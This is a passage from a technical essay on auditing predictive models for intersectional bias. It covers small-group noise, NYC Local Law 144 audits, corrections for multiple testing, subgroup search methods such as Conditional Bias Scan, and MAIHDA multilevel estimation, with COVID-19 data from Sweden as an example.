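| 3 | 8 | 100 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 4 | 16 | 50 | 11 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 32 | 25 | 16 points | 32 points |

With 32 groups, the best one scores nearly 95% on average and the worst just over 62%, although the model's true score is 80% for every group. If these scores were selection rates, the lowest would be about two thirds of the highest, and the model would fail the 80% rule.

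The bias arises because the auditor picks the two extreme groups after seeing the results. Each group's estimate is right on average, but the group with the highest score has probably been lucky and the one with the lowest unlucky. The bias shrinks as groups get larger, and would be about 5 points for 32 groups of 1,000. To judge a reported gap, a reader needs to know how many groups the auditor compared and how large they were. With the four large groups in Gender Shades, chance would produce a gap of about 4 points, far less than the 34-point gap for Face++. Among the 32 groups of 25, a 34-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. Corrections for multiple tests guard against these false alarms, and pooling makes the small groups' estimates less erratic.

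### Dropping, merging and minimum sizes

Most auditors deal with small groups by leaving them out or merging them. Both choices hide things.

Leaving out every group with fewer than 25 patients would remove nearly half of the 32 groups in the diabetes data but less than 5% of the patients. The overall results would hardly change, so readers would have little reason to notice the omission. The largest gap between groups would usually shrink, partly because the analysis would drop noisy estimates and partly because it would drop any small groups the model served badly.

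Merging small groups keeps the people in the audit but averages their results. Foulds and colleagues put Native Americans in the "other" race category in their census data. They did the same with Asian and Native American defendants in COMPAS, a dataset about a system that predicts reoffending. Suppose such a category has 30 people for whom the model is 90% accurate and 10 for whom it is 50% accurate. The merged accuracy is 80%, which could easily match everyone else's. Single-attribute audits hide intersectional groups through the same averaging, but merging is worse in one respect, because people in an "other" category may have nothing in common except that their groups are small in the data.

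A fixed minimum size prevents the auditor from choosing which groups to drop after seeing the results. But any particular number is arbitrary, and a group that just meets it can still have a very imprecise result. Minimums also usually count people, although the measure may depend on the number of true cases. With a minimum of 100 patients and a 20% base rate, the smallest group allowed has about 20 true cases, and its false negative rate has a margin of error of 20 points. It is better to list every group with its size and margin of error, and to say which groups are too small to judge.

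### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's rules for hiring software include a minimum group size. Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the method. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. If the tool only scores people, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for their combinations, which make 14 intersectional groups.

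An auditor may leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratio calculations. DCWP added this exemption after public comments on its second draft, and it matches federal guidelines on employee selection, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) point out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the published summary must still give the number of applicants in the category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion.

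The rule includes two invented audits as examples. In one, 2,571 people apply and the tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one of the 14 that fails the 80% rule, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could leave this ratio out because these women are only 0.7% of the applicants. That would be defensible, since 17 people are too few to show whether the tool disadvantages the group, but someone who read only the remaining ratios would think every group had passed.

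The other example has 168 applicants, and two of its groups have four people each. Each of these groups is 2.4% of the total, so the exemption does not apply. But an auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, so a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100% and every other group's impact ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

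Combining attributes also pushes more people under the threshold. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) gives the city's population by race and sex. In an applicant pool that mirrored the city, 6 of the 14 groups would fall below 2%. People of two or more races make up 3.4% of residents, so an auditor would have to include them when comparing races. But women of two or more races make up 1.8% and men 1.6%, so the auditor could leave out both when comparing combinations of race and sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas.ai sells bias audits, argue that the law systematically excludes such groups and that the city should abolish the exemption. "Excludes" is a little strong, since audits must still report these groups' counts and rates. Abolishing the exemption would add more ratios like the one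 based on 17 women, with no indication of their uncertainty unless the city also required margins of error.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Auditors had often used the exemption to omit the ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Of the audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. The law does not require employers to act on a low ratio.

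Missing data made the small groups even harder to assess. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be under the deliberately extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead distributed these applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. For the smallest groups, even a few applicants with missing data meant that the ratio could have been almost anything.

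The rule also allows an employer with too few records for a statistically significant audit to use invented test data, or to add its records to those of other employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports they examined. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, which avoids the problem of small groups but gives no information about the tool. Combining employers' records is sounder, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

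Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's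 recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including over automated hiring tools.

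## Testing many groups and searching for the worst-served one

A significance test tells an auditor how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. By convention, auditors flag a gap when that probability, the p-value, is below 5%. An auditor who tests one group that the model treats fairly therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

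$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

and an audit produces 1.6 false alarms on average. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tests, the auditor flags only groups with a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as they do if the auditor also tests broader groups. Two sexes, four age bands and four races make 32 full combinations, and adding all women, all older women, all Hispanic people and every other broader group brings the total to 74.

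The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, the one after that with 0.05/30, and stops at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $k \times 0.05/32$ and flags every group up to the last one that passes. Suppose the four smallest of 32 p-values are as follows and the rest are above 0.05:

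| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 |
| 0.0016 | 0.00156 | 0.00161 | 0.00313 |
| 0.0040 | 0.00156 | 0.00167 | 0.00469 |
| 0.0060 | 0.00156 | 0.00172 | 0.00625 |

Bonferroni flags one group, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Stricter significance thresholds cause auditors to miss more disparities. With 1,090 people in each of two groups, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy. If this is one of 32 comparisons and the auditor uses a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to 36%, and raising it back to 80% takes about 2,230 people per group. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what the auditor does after flagging a group. A false alarm does little harm if the auditor will simply collect more data on that group.

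### Testing the group that looks worst

Testing only the group with the worst result does not avoid the multiple-testing problem, because choosing that group means comparing all of them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for every group, and an audit covers 32 groups of 25 people. In any one group, the chance that the model is right for 15 or fewer people is 1.7%, low enough that a test of that group alone would report a significant disparity. But the chance of a result that low in at least one of the 32 groups is 43%.

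One remedy is to find the worst-served group in half of the data and test it in the other half. The auditor has to settle the group's definition and the performance measure before looking at the second half. But splitting shrinks groups that were already small. An even split of the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data would leave three in each half. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a general review of subgroup methods, that rare groups may disappear from one half altogether.

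The auditor can instead keep all the data and compare the worst group's result with the worst result that chance would produce across every group they could have picked.

### The burden of proof

Corrections do not settle what to conclude about a group with too little data. Himmelreich and colleagues show that the answer depends on the presumption. Let $m$ be the model's observed accuracy in a group of $n$ people and $c$ the accuracy that every group deserves. Under the optimist's test, the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, and it fails if

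$$m + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} < c$$

Under the pessimist's test, it is unfair unless the data show otherwise, and it passes only if

$$m - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} > c$$

Suppose the required accuracy is 0.70 and the group has 25 people. The model fails the optimist's test only if its observed accuracy is below about 0.54, and passes the pessimist's test only if that accuracy is above about 0.83, which means at least 21 correct decisions. With 14 to 20 correct decisions, the result depends on which presumption the test starts from.

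With groups of 25, both tests make serious mistakes. A model whose true accuracy for a group is only 60% has a 73% chance of passing the optimist's test. A model that is right for 80% of every group has only a 42% chance of passing the pessimist's test for one group, and because it must pass for every group to count as fair, its chance with 32 groups is about one in a trillion. The pessimist's test therefore suits high-risk uses where the developer can be made to collect more data, because without more data almost no model would pass an intersectional audit.

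The formulas also fail for tiny groups, because they give a margin of error of zero when the model is right, or wrong, about everyone. A group of one would pass the pessimist's test after a single correct decision. An exact binomial calculation avoids this. At a threshold of 0.70, no group smaller than nine can pass, and a group of nine passes only if every decision is correct. In a group of 25, the number of correct decisions needed to pass rises from 21 to 22.

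Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test may reward developers for not gathering data, since a developer with no data on a group can never fail. In their retraining experiments, the highest standard that each model could meet under the test tended to rise with more data. This suggests that the incentive is harmless, but the models also improved as the training data grew. Collecting extra records only to evaluate a finished model doesn't improve it, and may expose a failure.

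### Bounds for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a bound on each group's disparity so that all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An auditor can then pick the worst group after seeing the results and report its bound without further correction. The method needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes on data held out from training.

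A group's disparity $\epsilon(G)$ is its average on some measure minus a target, for example its false positive rate minus everyone's. The method relies on the bootstrap, which imitates the luck of sampling by drawing new datasets from the one the auditor has:

1. Calculate the disparity $\hat\epsilon(G)$ of every group in the audit data, and its share of the records, $\hat P(G)$.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the audit data, with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculate every disparity.
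3. Subtract each group's original disparity from its new one to get an error. Multiply the error by the group's share in the original data and by its share in the new data, and divide by a scaling factor $\hat s(G)$. Keep only the largest result across all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The value that 95% of the largest results do not exceed is $t^*$.
5. Give each group the lower bound

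$$\epsilon_{\text{lb}}(G) = \hat\epsilon(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat P(G)^2}$$

Reversing the signs gives upper bounds. Taking the largest error in step 3 accounts for the number of groups. It also accounts for overlap between them, because a resample that happens to include many women the model served badly will usually include many older women it served badly too. Bonferroni does not use this connection, so it is stricter than necessary.

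The multiplication and scaling in step 3 deal with small groups. Without them, the largest error would nearly always come from the smallest group, and every other group would get a margin wide enough for that one. Multiplying by the two shares prevents this, but without the scaling, the margin would grow with the inverse square of a group's share. A group with 1% of the records would then have a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 10%. Cherian and Candès therefore make $\hat s(G)$ proportional to the group's share raised to the power 1.5, which reduces the ratio to about 3, the same as for an ordinary margin of error. Below a minimum share, which they set at 1% in their experiments, the scaling factor stops shrinking, so a group with half the minimum share has a margin four times as wide as a group at the minimum. The method therefore covers very small groups, but their bounds are usually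 too wide to be informative.

The guarantee becomes exact only as the dataset grows. In one simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a model works well enough for a group and flagging a group it serves badly, and a group can receive neither a certificate nor a flag. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags.

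They tried both on COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as high risk. Among 6,781 defendants, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, allowing 10% of flags to be false. They flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every other group under 25. COMPAS's developer had replied to earlier criticism by pointing out that a high-risk label is as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones. Cherian and Candès certified, with 90% confidence, that high-risk Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than high-risk white ones. The group that an audit identifies as worst served depends on the measure as well as on the data. When they looked instead for groups in which a high-risk label was at least 5 points less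 accurate than average, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

### Different tests for large and small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of test on the amount of data. The method compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone outside it. The auditor counts selected and rejected people inside and outside the group and, if all four counts are at least 30, uses a Wald test. This test divides the difference in rates by its standard error and treats the result as normally distributed, an approximation that is accurate only for large samples.

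If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. The test starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the auditor believes before seeing the data. The default prior makes every possible set of proportions equally likely. Combining the prior with the four counts gives a distribution of plausible proportions. The auditor draws many samples from this distribution, calculates the difference in selection rates for each, and finds the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If zero lies outside this range, the auditor reports a disparity.

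The "no-power zone" in Ferrara's thesis comes from this method. If a tool rejects 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections to show a significant disadvantage, and if it rejects 50%, the group needs at least 9. If it rejects 90%, a group with fewer than about 35 members cannot show a significant disadvantage even if the tool rejects every member. This matters for hiring software, which often rejects most applicants.

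The default prior can mislead when selections are very rare. Suppose a tool selects 1% of a large applicant pool and rejects the only member of some group. The range of plausible selection rates for that group runs from about 1.3% to 84%, all of it above 1%, so under the test, the tool would count as significantly favouring the group. Ferrara and colleagues allow auditors to supply a prior based on earlier data, which would prevent this.

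The procedure also tests each group at the same 5% level, so an auditor with 32 groups still needs one of the corrections for multiple tests. Because it tests for any nonzero difference, a difference of half a percentage point in a very large group can count as a violation. Cherian and Candès avoid this by testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

### Why the search is hard

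The methods described so far assume a list of groups, which is easy to produce in most audits. If sex has two values, race six, age five, disability two and marital status four, there are 1,889 groups, including those defined by only some of the attributes, and a computer can check them all in moments. But with 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion. The number grows even faster if a group can combine several values of one attribute, such as "aged under 25 or over 80". Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, point out that four attributes with five values each give about a million such groups.

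If a model selects few women over 80, the rule "female and over 80" helps predict its decisions. Conversely, any rule about protected attributes that predicts the decisions better than a constant guess identifies a group with an unusual selection rate. Auditing a rich class of groups is therefore as hard as learning the best rule from that class when no rule fits the data perfectly. Kearns and colleagues used this equivalence to prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the worst group in every case, even if each group is a simple combination of attribute values. Many real datasets are much easier than the worst case.

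Slice finders, which developers use to debug models, reduce the search by skipping groups. They rely on the fact that adding a condition can never make a group larger. If a dataset has six Hispanic women over 80 and the minimum size is 25, the program can skip every narrower group of Hispanic women over 80. DivExplorer uses this principle to list every group above the minimum size, with the difference between its error rate and the overall one. SliceLine scores groups on size and average error, and skips the narrower groups inside a group when none of them could score high enough to reach the top of the list. Slice Finder starts with single attributes and adds conditions only to groups that do not already show a large and significant problem, so it reports broad groups rather than the narrower ones inside them.

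All three tools can miss the people an intersectional audit is most meant to find. A minimum group size excludes the smallest groups from the comparison, and a preference for broad groups may lead a tool to report "women" when most of the errors affect older women of one race.

Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest difference between a group's share of the selected and its share of the rejected, taken over all combinations of attribute values. It therefore picks out the same worst group as subgroup fairness. The data needed to estimate it grows in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of groups grows exponentially. Němeček and colleagues search for the group with mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver chooses the conditions, such as "female" or "over 80", that make the difference largest. The solver can rule out many combinations at once and prove that no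 remaining one gives a larger difference. This may still take exponential time, but Němeček and colleagues note that solvers have become about 22% more efficient each year, apart from hardware improvements.

The search is limited to simple combinations because a more flexible rule might return pieces of several groups, which would be hard to interpret or act on. The measure depends on how often the model selects people. For a model that selects 1% of people, it is about 100 times the weighted gap, so a limit that suits one definition does not suit the other.

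Auditors of image and language models can sometimes create test cases for groups that are missing from their data. In *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Bin, Choi and colleagues generate images of people with a diffusion model. They choose which combinations of attributes to show with a software-testing technique that covers every combination of a few attributes at a time, instead of every full combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations, but six well-chosen ones contain every possible pair of values. However, a design that covers only pairs could miss a problem that affects a single combination of four attributes. The generated images may also have flaws that differ between groups.

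### Conditional Bias Scan

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) describes Conditional Bias Scan, which searches a very large number of groups and then tests the worst one, accounting for having picked it from so many. Zhang and Neill's earlier scan looked for the group whose predictions were furthest from its actual outcomes. Conditional Bias Scan instead compares a group with its counterpart outside a protected class, for example Black women with women who are not Black.

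The auditor first chooses the protected class and the kind of fairness to check. A separation scan compares predictions among people with the same outcome, for example by comparing false positive rates. A sufficiency scan compares outcomes among people with the same prediction, for example by checking calibration.

Next, the auditor estimates what would be expected for each member of the class if membership made no difference. To do this, the auditor fits a statistical model to data on people outside the class, giving more weight to those whose other characteristics resemble the members'. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how good this statistical model is.

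The scan then looks for the group in which the observed results differ most from the expected ones. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the event occurred for person $i$ (for example, the tool flagged a defendant who did not reoffend) and 0 if not, and let $\hat I_i$ be its expected probability. In most versions of the scan, the score of group $S$ is

$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S}\Bigl[I_i \ln q - \ln\bigl(1 + (q-1)\hat I_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

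where $q$ is the factor by which the odds of the event differ from expectation. Suppose a group has 100 defendants who did not reoffend, and the tool flags 44 of them when the expected number is 20. The best-fitting $q$ is about 3.1 and the score is 14.7. The same rates in a group of 10 give a score of 1.5. A small group therefore needs a much larger gap to come out on top.

The scan searches for the highest-scoring group by improving one attribute at a time while holding the others fixed. An attribute with 10 values has 1,023 possible subsets, but the form of the score lets the scan find the best one by checking only 10. The scan moves from attribute to attribute until the score stops rising, then restarts from random points because a higher-scoring group may exist. The auditor can add a penalty for complicated group descriptions.

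Finally, a permutation test repeats the search on shuffled versions of the data, in which any link between the class and the results is due to chance. The auditor compares the real score with the highest score from each of these searches. Unlike a conventional test, this corrects for having picked the worst group.

Boxer and colleagues tested the method in a 2023 preprint of the paper by planting biases in 100 partly artificial datasets. They used the characteristics of real COMPAS defendants but generated the outcomes and predictions. In each dataset, they chose a random group within a random protected class and either raised the group's predicted risks or lowered its true risks. For instance, an increase of 1 in the log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 73%. They scored each method by the number of people in both the planted group and the group the method found, divided by the number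 in at least one of them.

All four versions of Conditional Bias Scan identified the planted group more accurately than GerryFair, which implements the approach of Kearns and colleagues, and Multiaccuracy Boost. The other two methods came close only when the bias affected the entire protected class. This is good evidence that the scan can locate a bias confined to part of a class. But Boxer and colleagues had to modify the other two methods for the comparison, and the planted groups were combinations of attribute values, which is exactly the form the scan is designed to find. Real biases may not follow such neat combinations.

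Another experiment raised a group's true and predicted risks together, so the model stayed well calibrated. The sufficiency scans flagged no bias, but the separation scans did, because a group with a higher base rate tends to have more false positives. An auditor who runs only a separation scan therefore cannot tell a difference in base rates from a fault in the model.

In the COMPAS data, the separation scans found that the disparity in false positives was most significant for Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44% of Black men and 19% of non-Black men high risk. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for non-Black defendants, so the gap was only 3 points wider among men (25 points) than overall (22 points). The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants.

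COMPAS scores were well calibrated for older and younger defendants overall, but men aged 25 or over with at most five previous offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and similar scores. COMPAS therefore overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's, and checking calibration by age alone would not have revealed this.

The 2026 paper also reports significant intersectional biases in a model trained on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, which is small for this purpose. When Himmelreich and colleagues split it by sex, marital status and age, one group contained only two young divorced or separated men. The scan can merge values to form larger groups, and its permutation test limits false positives. But with so few records, estimates for any group it finds will be imprecise, and the gap will probably look smaller in a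 new sample.

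## How health researchers estimate outcomes for small intersections

Corrections for multiple tests help an auditor decide which gaps to believe, but they don't change the estimates. If three of six Hispanic women over 80 have some outcome, their measured rate is still 50% after the correction. Health researchers face the same problem with small groups when they measure disease at the intersections of sex, race, income and age. Since 2015, some of them have used data on other groups to help estimate the rate for a small one. An auditor can do the same with a model's errors as the outcome instead of illness or death.

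### Cross-tabulation, interaction terms and decision trees

Cross-tabulation is disaggregated evaluation applied to health outcomes. Regression instead estimates an effect for each attribute. A regression with only main effects adds one amount for being a woman and another for being Black, so it estimates Black women's outcomes using the sum of the two. An interaction term adds a further amount for being both.

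Leaving out the interaction term can lead researchers to misidentify which groups are disadvantaged. Holman and Walker (2020), in *Understanding unequal ageing*, describe a study of referrals for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for examining the heart. Its main-effects regression suggested that doctors referred men more than women and white patients more than Black patients. With the interaction term in the model, Black women were the only group with lower odds of referral.

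Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, reviewed the intersectional studies published between 1989 and May 2020 and found 681 that analysed original data. The table gives the share that used each main method. Some studies used more than one.

| Method | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Regression with each intersection as its own category, or a separate regression for each | 29.7% |
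| Regression with interaction terms | 28.8% |
| Regression with main effects only | 17.3% |
| Descriptive figures only, such as cross-tabulations | 13.5% |
| Multilevel analysis of strata (MAIHDA) | 1.5% |
| Decision trees | 1.0% |

Bauer and colleagues judged the methods to be mostly simple and often misapplied. Among the 617 studies with clearly defined groups, 81% used a method that allowed each intersection to have its own outcome, but only 58% reported results for all the intersections they set out to study. Nearly three quarters of the 681 studies combined two or three attributes, which keeps the number of groups small enough for almost any method.

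Older methods work less well as the number of attributes grows. A regression with every possible interaction has as many coefficients as there are groups and gives the same estimates as the cross-tabulation, so its estimates for small groups are just as noisy. A decision tree avoids the long list of coefficients. It splits the sample on the attribute that best separates people with the outcome from people without it, then keeps splitting each part until further splits no longer help. The parts that remain are the groups. A single tree gives no margin of error, and a slightly different sample can produce different groups.

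### The steps of MAIHDA

The newer method is called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Multilevel models came into wide use for data such as exam results, where pupils belong to schools and researchers want to know how much of the variation lies between schools. In the intersectional version, which the sociologist Clare Evans proposed in 2015, intersectional groups, which health researchers call strata, take the place of schools.

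Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate the method on simulated data for 33,000 people, loosely modelled on an American health survey. The outcome is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. Combining two sexes, three racial groups, four levels of education, four of income and four age bands gives 384 strata, of which 37 have fewer than ten people.

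The analysis starts with a null model, which contains no attributes at all. The outcome of person $i$ in stratum $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\beta_0$ is an average across the strata, $u_j$ is the distance of stratum $j$ from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the person's distance from their own stratum's mean. The model assumes that both distances follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_u^2$ between strata and $\sigma_e^2$ within them. The variance partition coefficient is the share of the total that lies between strata:

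$$\text{VPC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

In the simulated data the two variances are 9.33 and 90.26, so the VPC is 9.4%. Over 90% of the variation in HbA1c is between people of the same sex, race, education, income and age band. The VPC measures the "discriminatory accuracy" in the method's name. When it is low, someone's stratum is a poor predictor of their individual outcome, which is a reason not to label whole groups as high-risk. But the gaps between strata can still be large. Evans and colleagues cite a birthweight study in which strata accounted for only 2.9% of the variation among single births, while the highest and lowest predicted stratum means were 388 grams apart.

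For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having diabetes, the model works with log-odds and has no separate within-stratum variance. Researchers usually imagine an unobserved tendency towards the disease that produces a case when it passes some threshold. If that tendency follows a logistic distribution, its variance is $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, which researchers use in place of $\sigma_e^2$. In the diabetes example, the between-stratum variance is 0.39 and the VPC is about 11%. A stratum one standard deviation above the average has a diabetes rate of about 23%, and a stratum one standard deviation below has a rate of about 8%.

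The next step is a main-effects model, which adds the attributes themselves:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1j} + \dots + \beta_p x_{pj} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the stratum has some characteristic, such as being female, and 0 if not. Because the model has no interaction terms, $u_j$ is now the stratum's residual, the difference between its outcome and the sum of its attributes' separate effects. A regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients for these data, while the main-effects model needs 13, plus one variance to describe all 384 residuals.

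Comparing the between-stratum variances of the two models gives the proportional change in variance:

$$\text{PCV} = \frac{\sigma_{u,\text{null}}^2 - \sigma_{u,\text{main}}^2}{\sigma_{u,\text{null}}^2}$$

For HbA1c, the variance falls from 9.33 to 0.80, so the PCV is 91%. The separate effects of the five attributes, added together, account for nearly all of the differences between strata, and the remaining 9% is interaction. Finally, researchers list the strata with the highest and lowest predicted outcomes, and those whose residuals have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The two lists can differ, since a stratum may have a large residual and still be better off than most. For diabetes, the predicted rates run from 4.9% among young, white, high-income college graduates to 40.5% among Black women over 60 with little schooling and a low-to-middle income.

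### How far a small stratum's estimate moves

MAIHDA does not report each stratum's raw result. Its estimate is a weighted average of the raw result and the value that the rest of the model predicts. For a stratum of $n_j$ people, the weight on the raw result is

$$R_j = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_j}$$

The term $\sigma_e^2/n_j$ is the variance that chance adds to the raw result. When it is large compared with the real differences between strata, the weight is close to zero.

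Suppose the overall rate of an outcome is 20%, the between-stratum variance is 0.0025 and the within-stratum variance is 0.16. The standard deviation between strata is then 5 percentage points, so under the model nearly all strata have true rates between 10% and 30%. A stratum of 6 people has a raw rate of 50%. Its weight is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.16/6), or 0.086, and the estimate is

$$0.086 \times 50\% + 0.914 \times 20\% \approx 22.6\%$$

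This estimate is reasonable for three cases among six people, because three or more cases would occur about one time in ten if their true rate were 20%. A stratum of 400 people with the same raw rate of 50% has a weight of 0.86 and an estimate of 45.9%.

The main-effects model uses a different target. Suppose the separate effects of the stratum's attributes add up to a rate of 40%, and main effects explain 90% of the between-stratum variance, leaving 0.00025 unexplained.

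| People in stratum | Raw rate | Null-model estimate | Main-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 64 | 50% | 35.0% | 40.9% |
| 400 | 50% | 45.9% | 43.8% |

For the six people, the main-effects estimate is far more plausible, because it draws on everyone who shares any of their attributes. But the model also puts less trust in any departure from the sum, and so the estimate for the 400 people is further from their raw rate than under the null model. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the software does the pooling on the log-odds scale, where no formula this simple holds exactly, but it behaves in the same way.)

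The choice of estimation method can make a large difference in real data. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The statistical advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, re-examine the reading scores of 5,451 German 15-year-olds in 40 strata. One stratum contained only three students, all immigrant boys whose parents had little education but high-status jobs. Their raw mean was 362, compared with an average of 478 across strata. The null model estimated their mean at 438 and the main-effects model at 458. The 96-point gap between the raw mean and the main-effects estimate is nearly one standard deviation of the test.

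### COVID-19 in Sweden

Löve, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality*, applied the method to every adult in Sweden from March 2020 to March 2022, a period with 67,997 hospitalisations and 15,895 deaths from COVID-19. They divided people under 70 and people aged 70 or over into 40 strata each, by sex, income (above or below the poverty threshold), education (with or without higher education) and birthplace. Birthplace was either Sweden or a country of high, upper-middle, lower-middle or low income. They analysed hospitalisation and death separately in each of four waves.

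Among people under 70, the strata accounted for 25% of the variation in mortality in the first wave and for 15%, 17% and 22% in the next three. For hospitalisation, the share was between 7% and 14% in both age groups. These shares are high for this kind of study, where most fall between 1% and 20%. But they describe variation in the unobserved tendency, with its assumed variance of 3.29, and don't measure how well a stratum predicts anyone's death. Only 1,748 of the 6.5 million people under 70 died of COVID-19, so nearly everyone in every stratum survived.

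The strata showed differences that single attributes hide. In the first two waves, the ten strata under 70 with the highest hospitalisation rates all consisted of migrant men. By the fourth wave, migrant women made up five of the ten. Among men aged 70 or over from low-income countries, first-wave mortality was nearly four times as high for those with low income and low education as for those with high income and high education. (The paper's stratum rates per 10,000 look about ten times too high beside its own totals, though the ratios between them should still hold.)

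The fourfold gap is based on few deaths. Sweden had about 4,900 residents of this age who were born in low-income countries, and 111 of them died of COVID-19 over the two years. Across eight strata and four waves, that averages between three and four deaths per stratum in each wave. Much of each estimate therefore comes from the other strata, and some of the changes in the strata's ranking from wave to wave are probably due to chance.

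Löve and colleagues concluded that most of the inequality was additive. Only three residuals were statistically significant among older people, and somewhat more among younger people, with the largest for men from low-income countries. Among those with higher education but low incomes, education did not give its usual protection. Löve and colleagues suggest that many highly educated migrants worked in essential jobs that exposed them to the virus. However, the small number of significant residuals is fairly weak evidence for additivity, because a residual is very unlikely to be significant in a stratum with only a handful of deaths.

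### What the residuals mean

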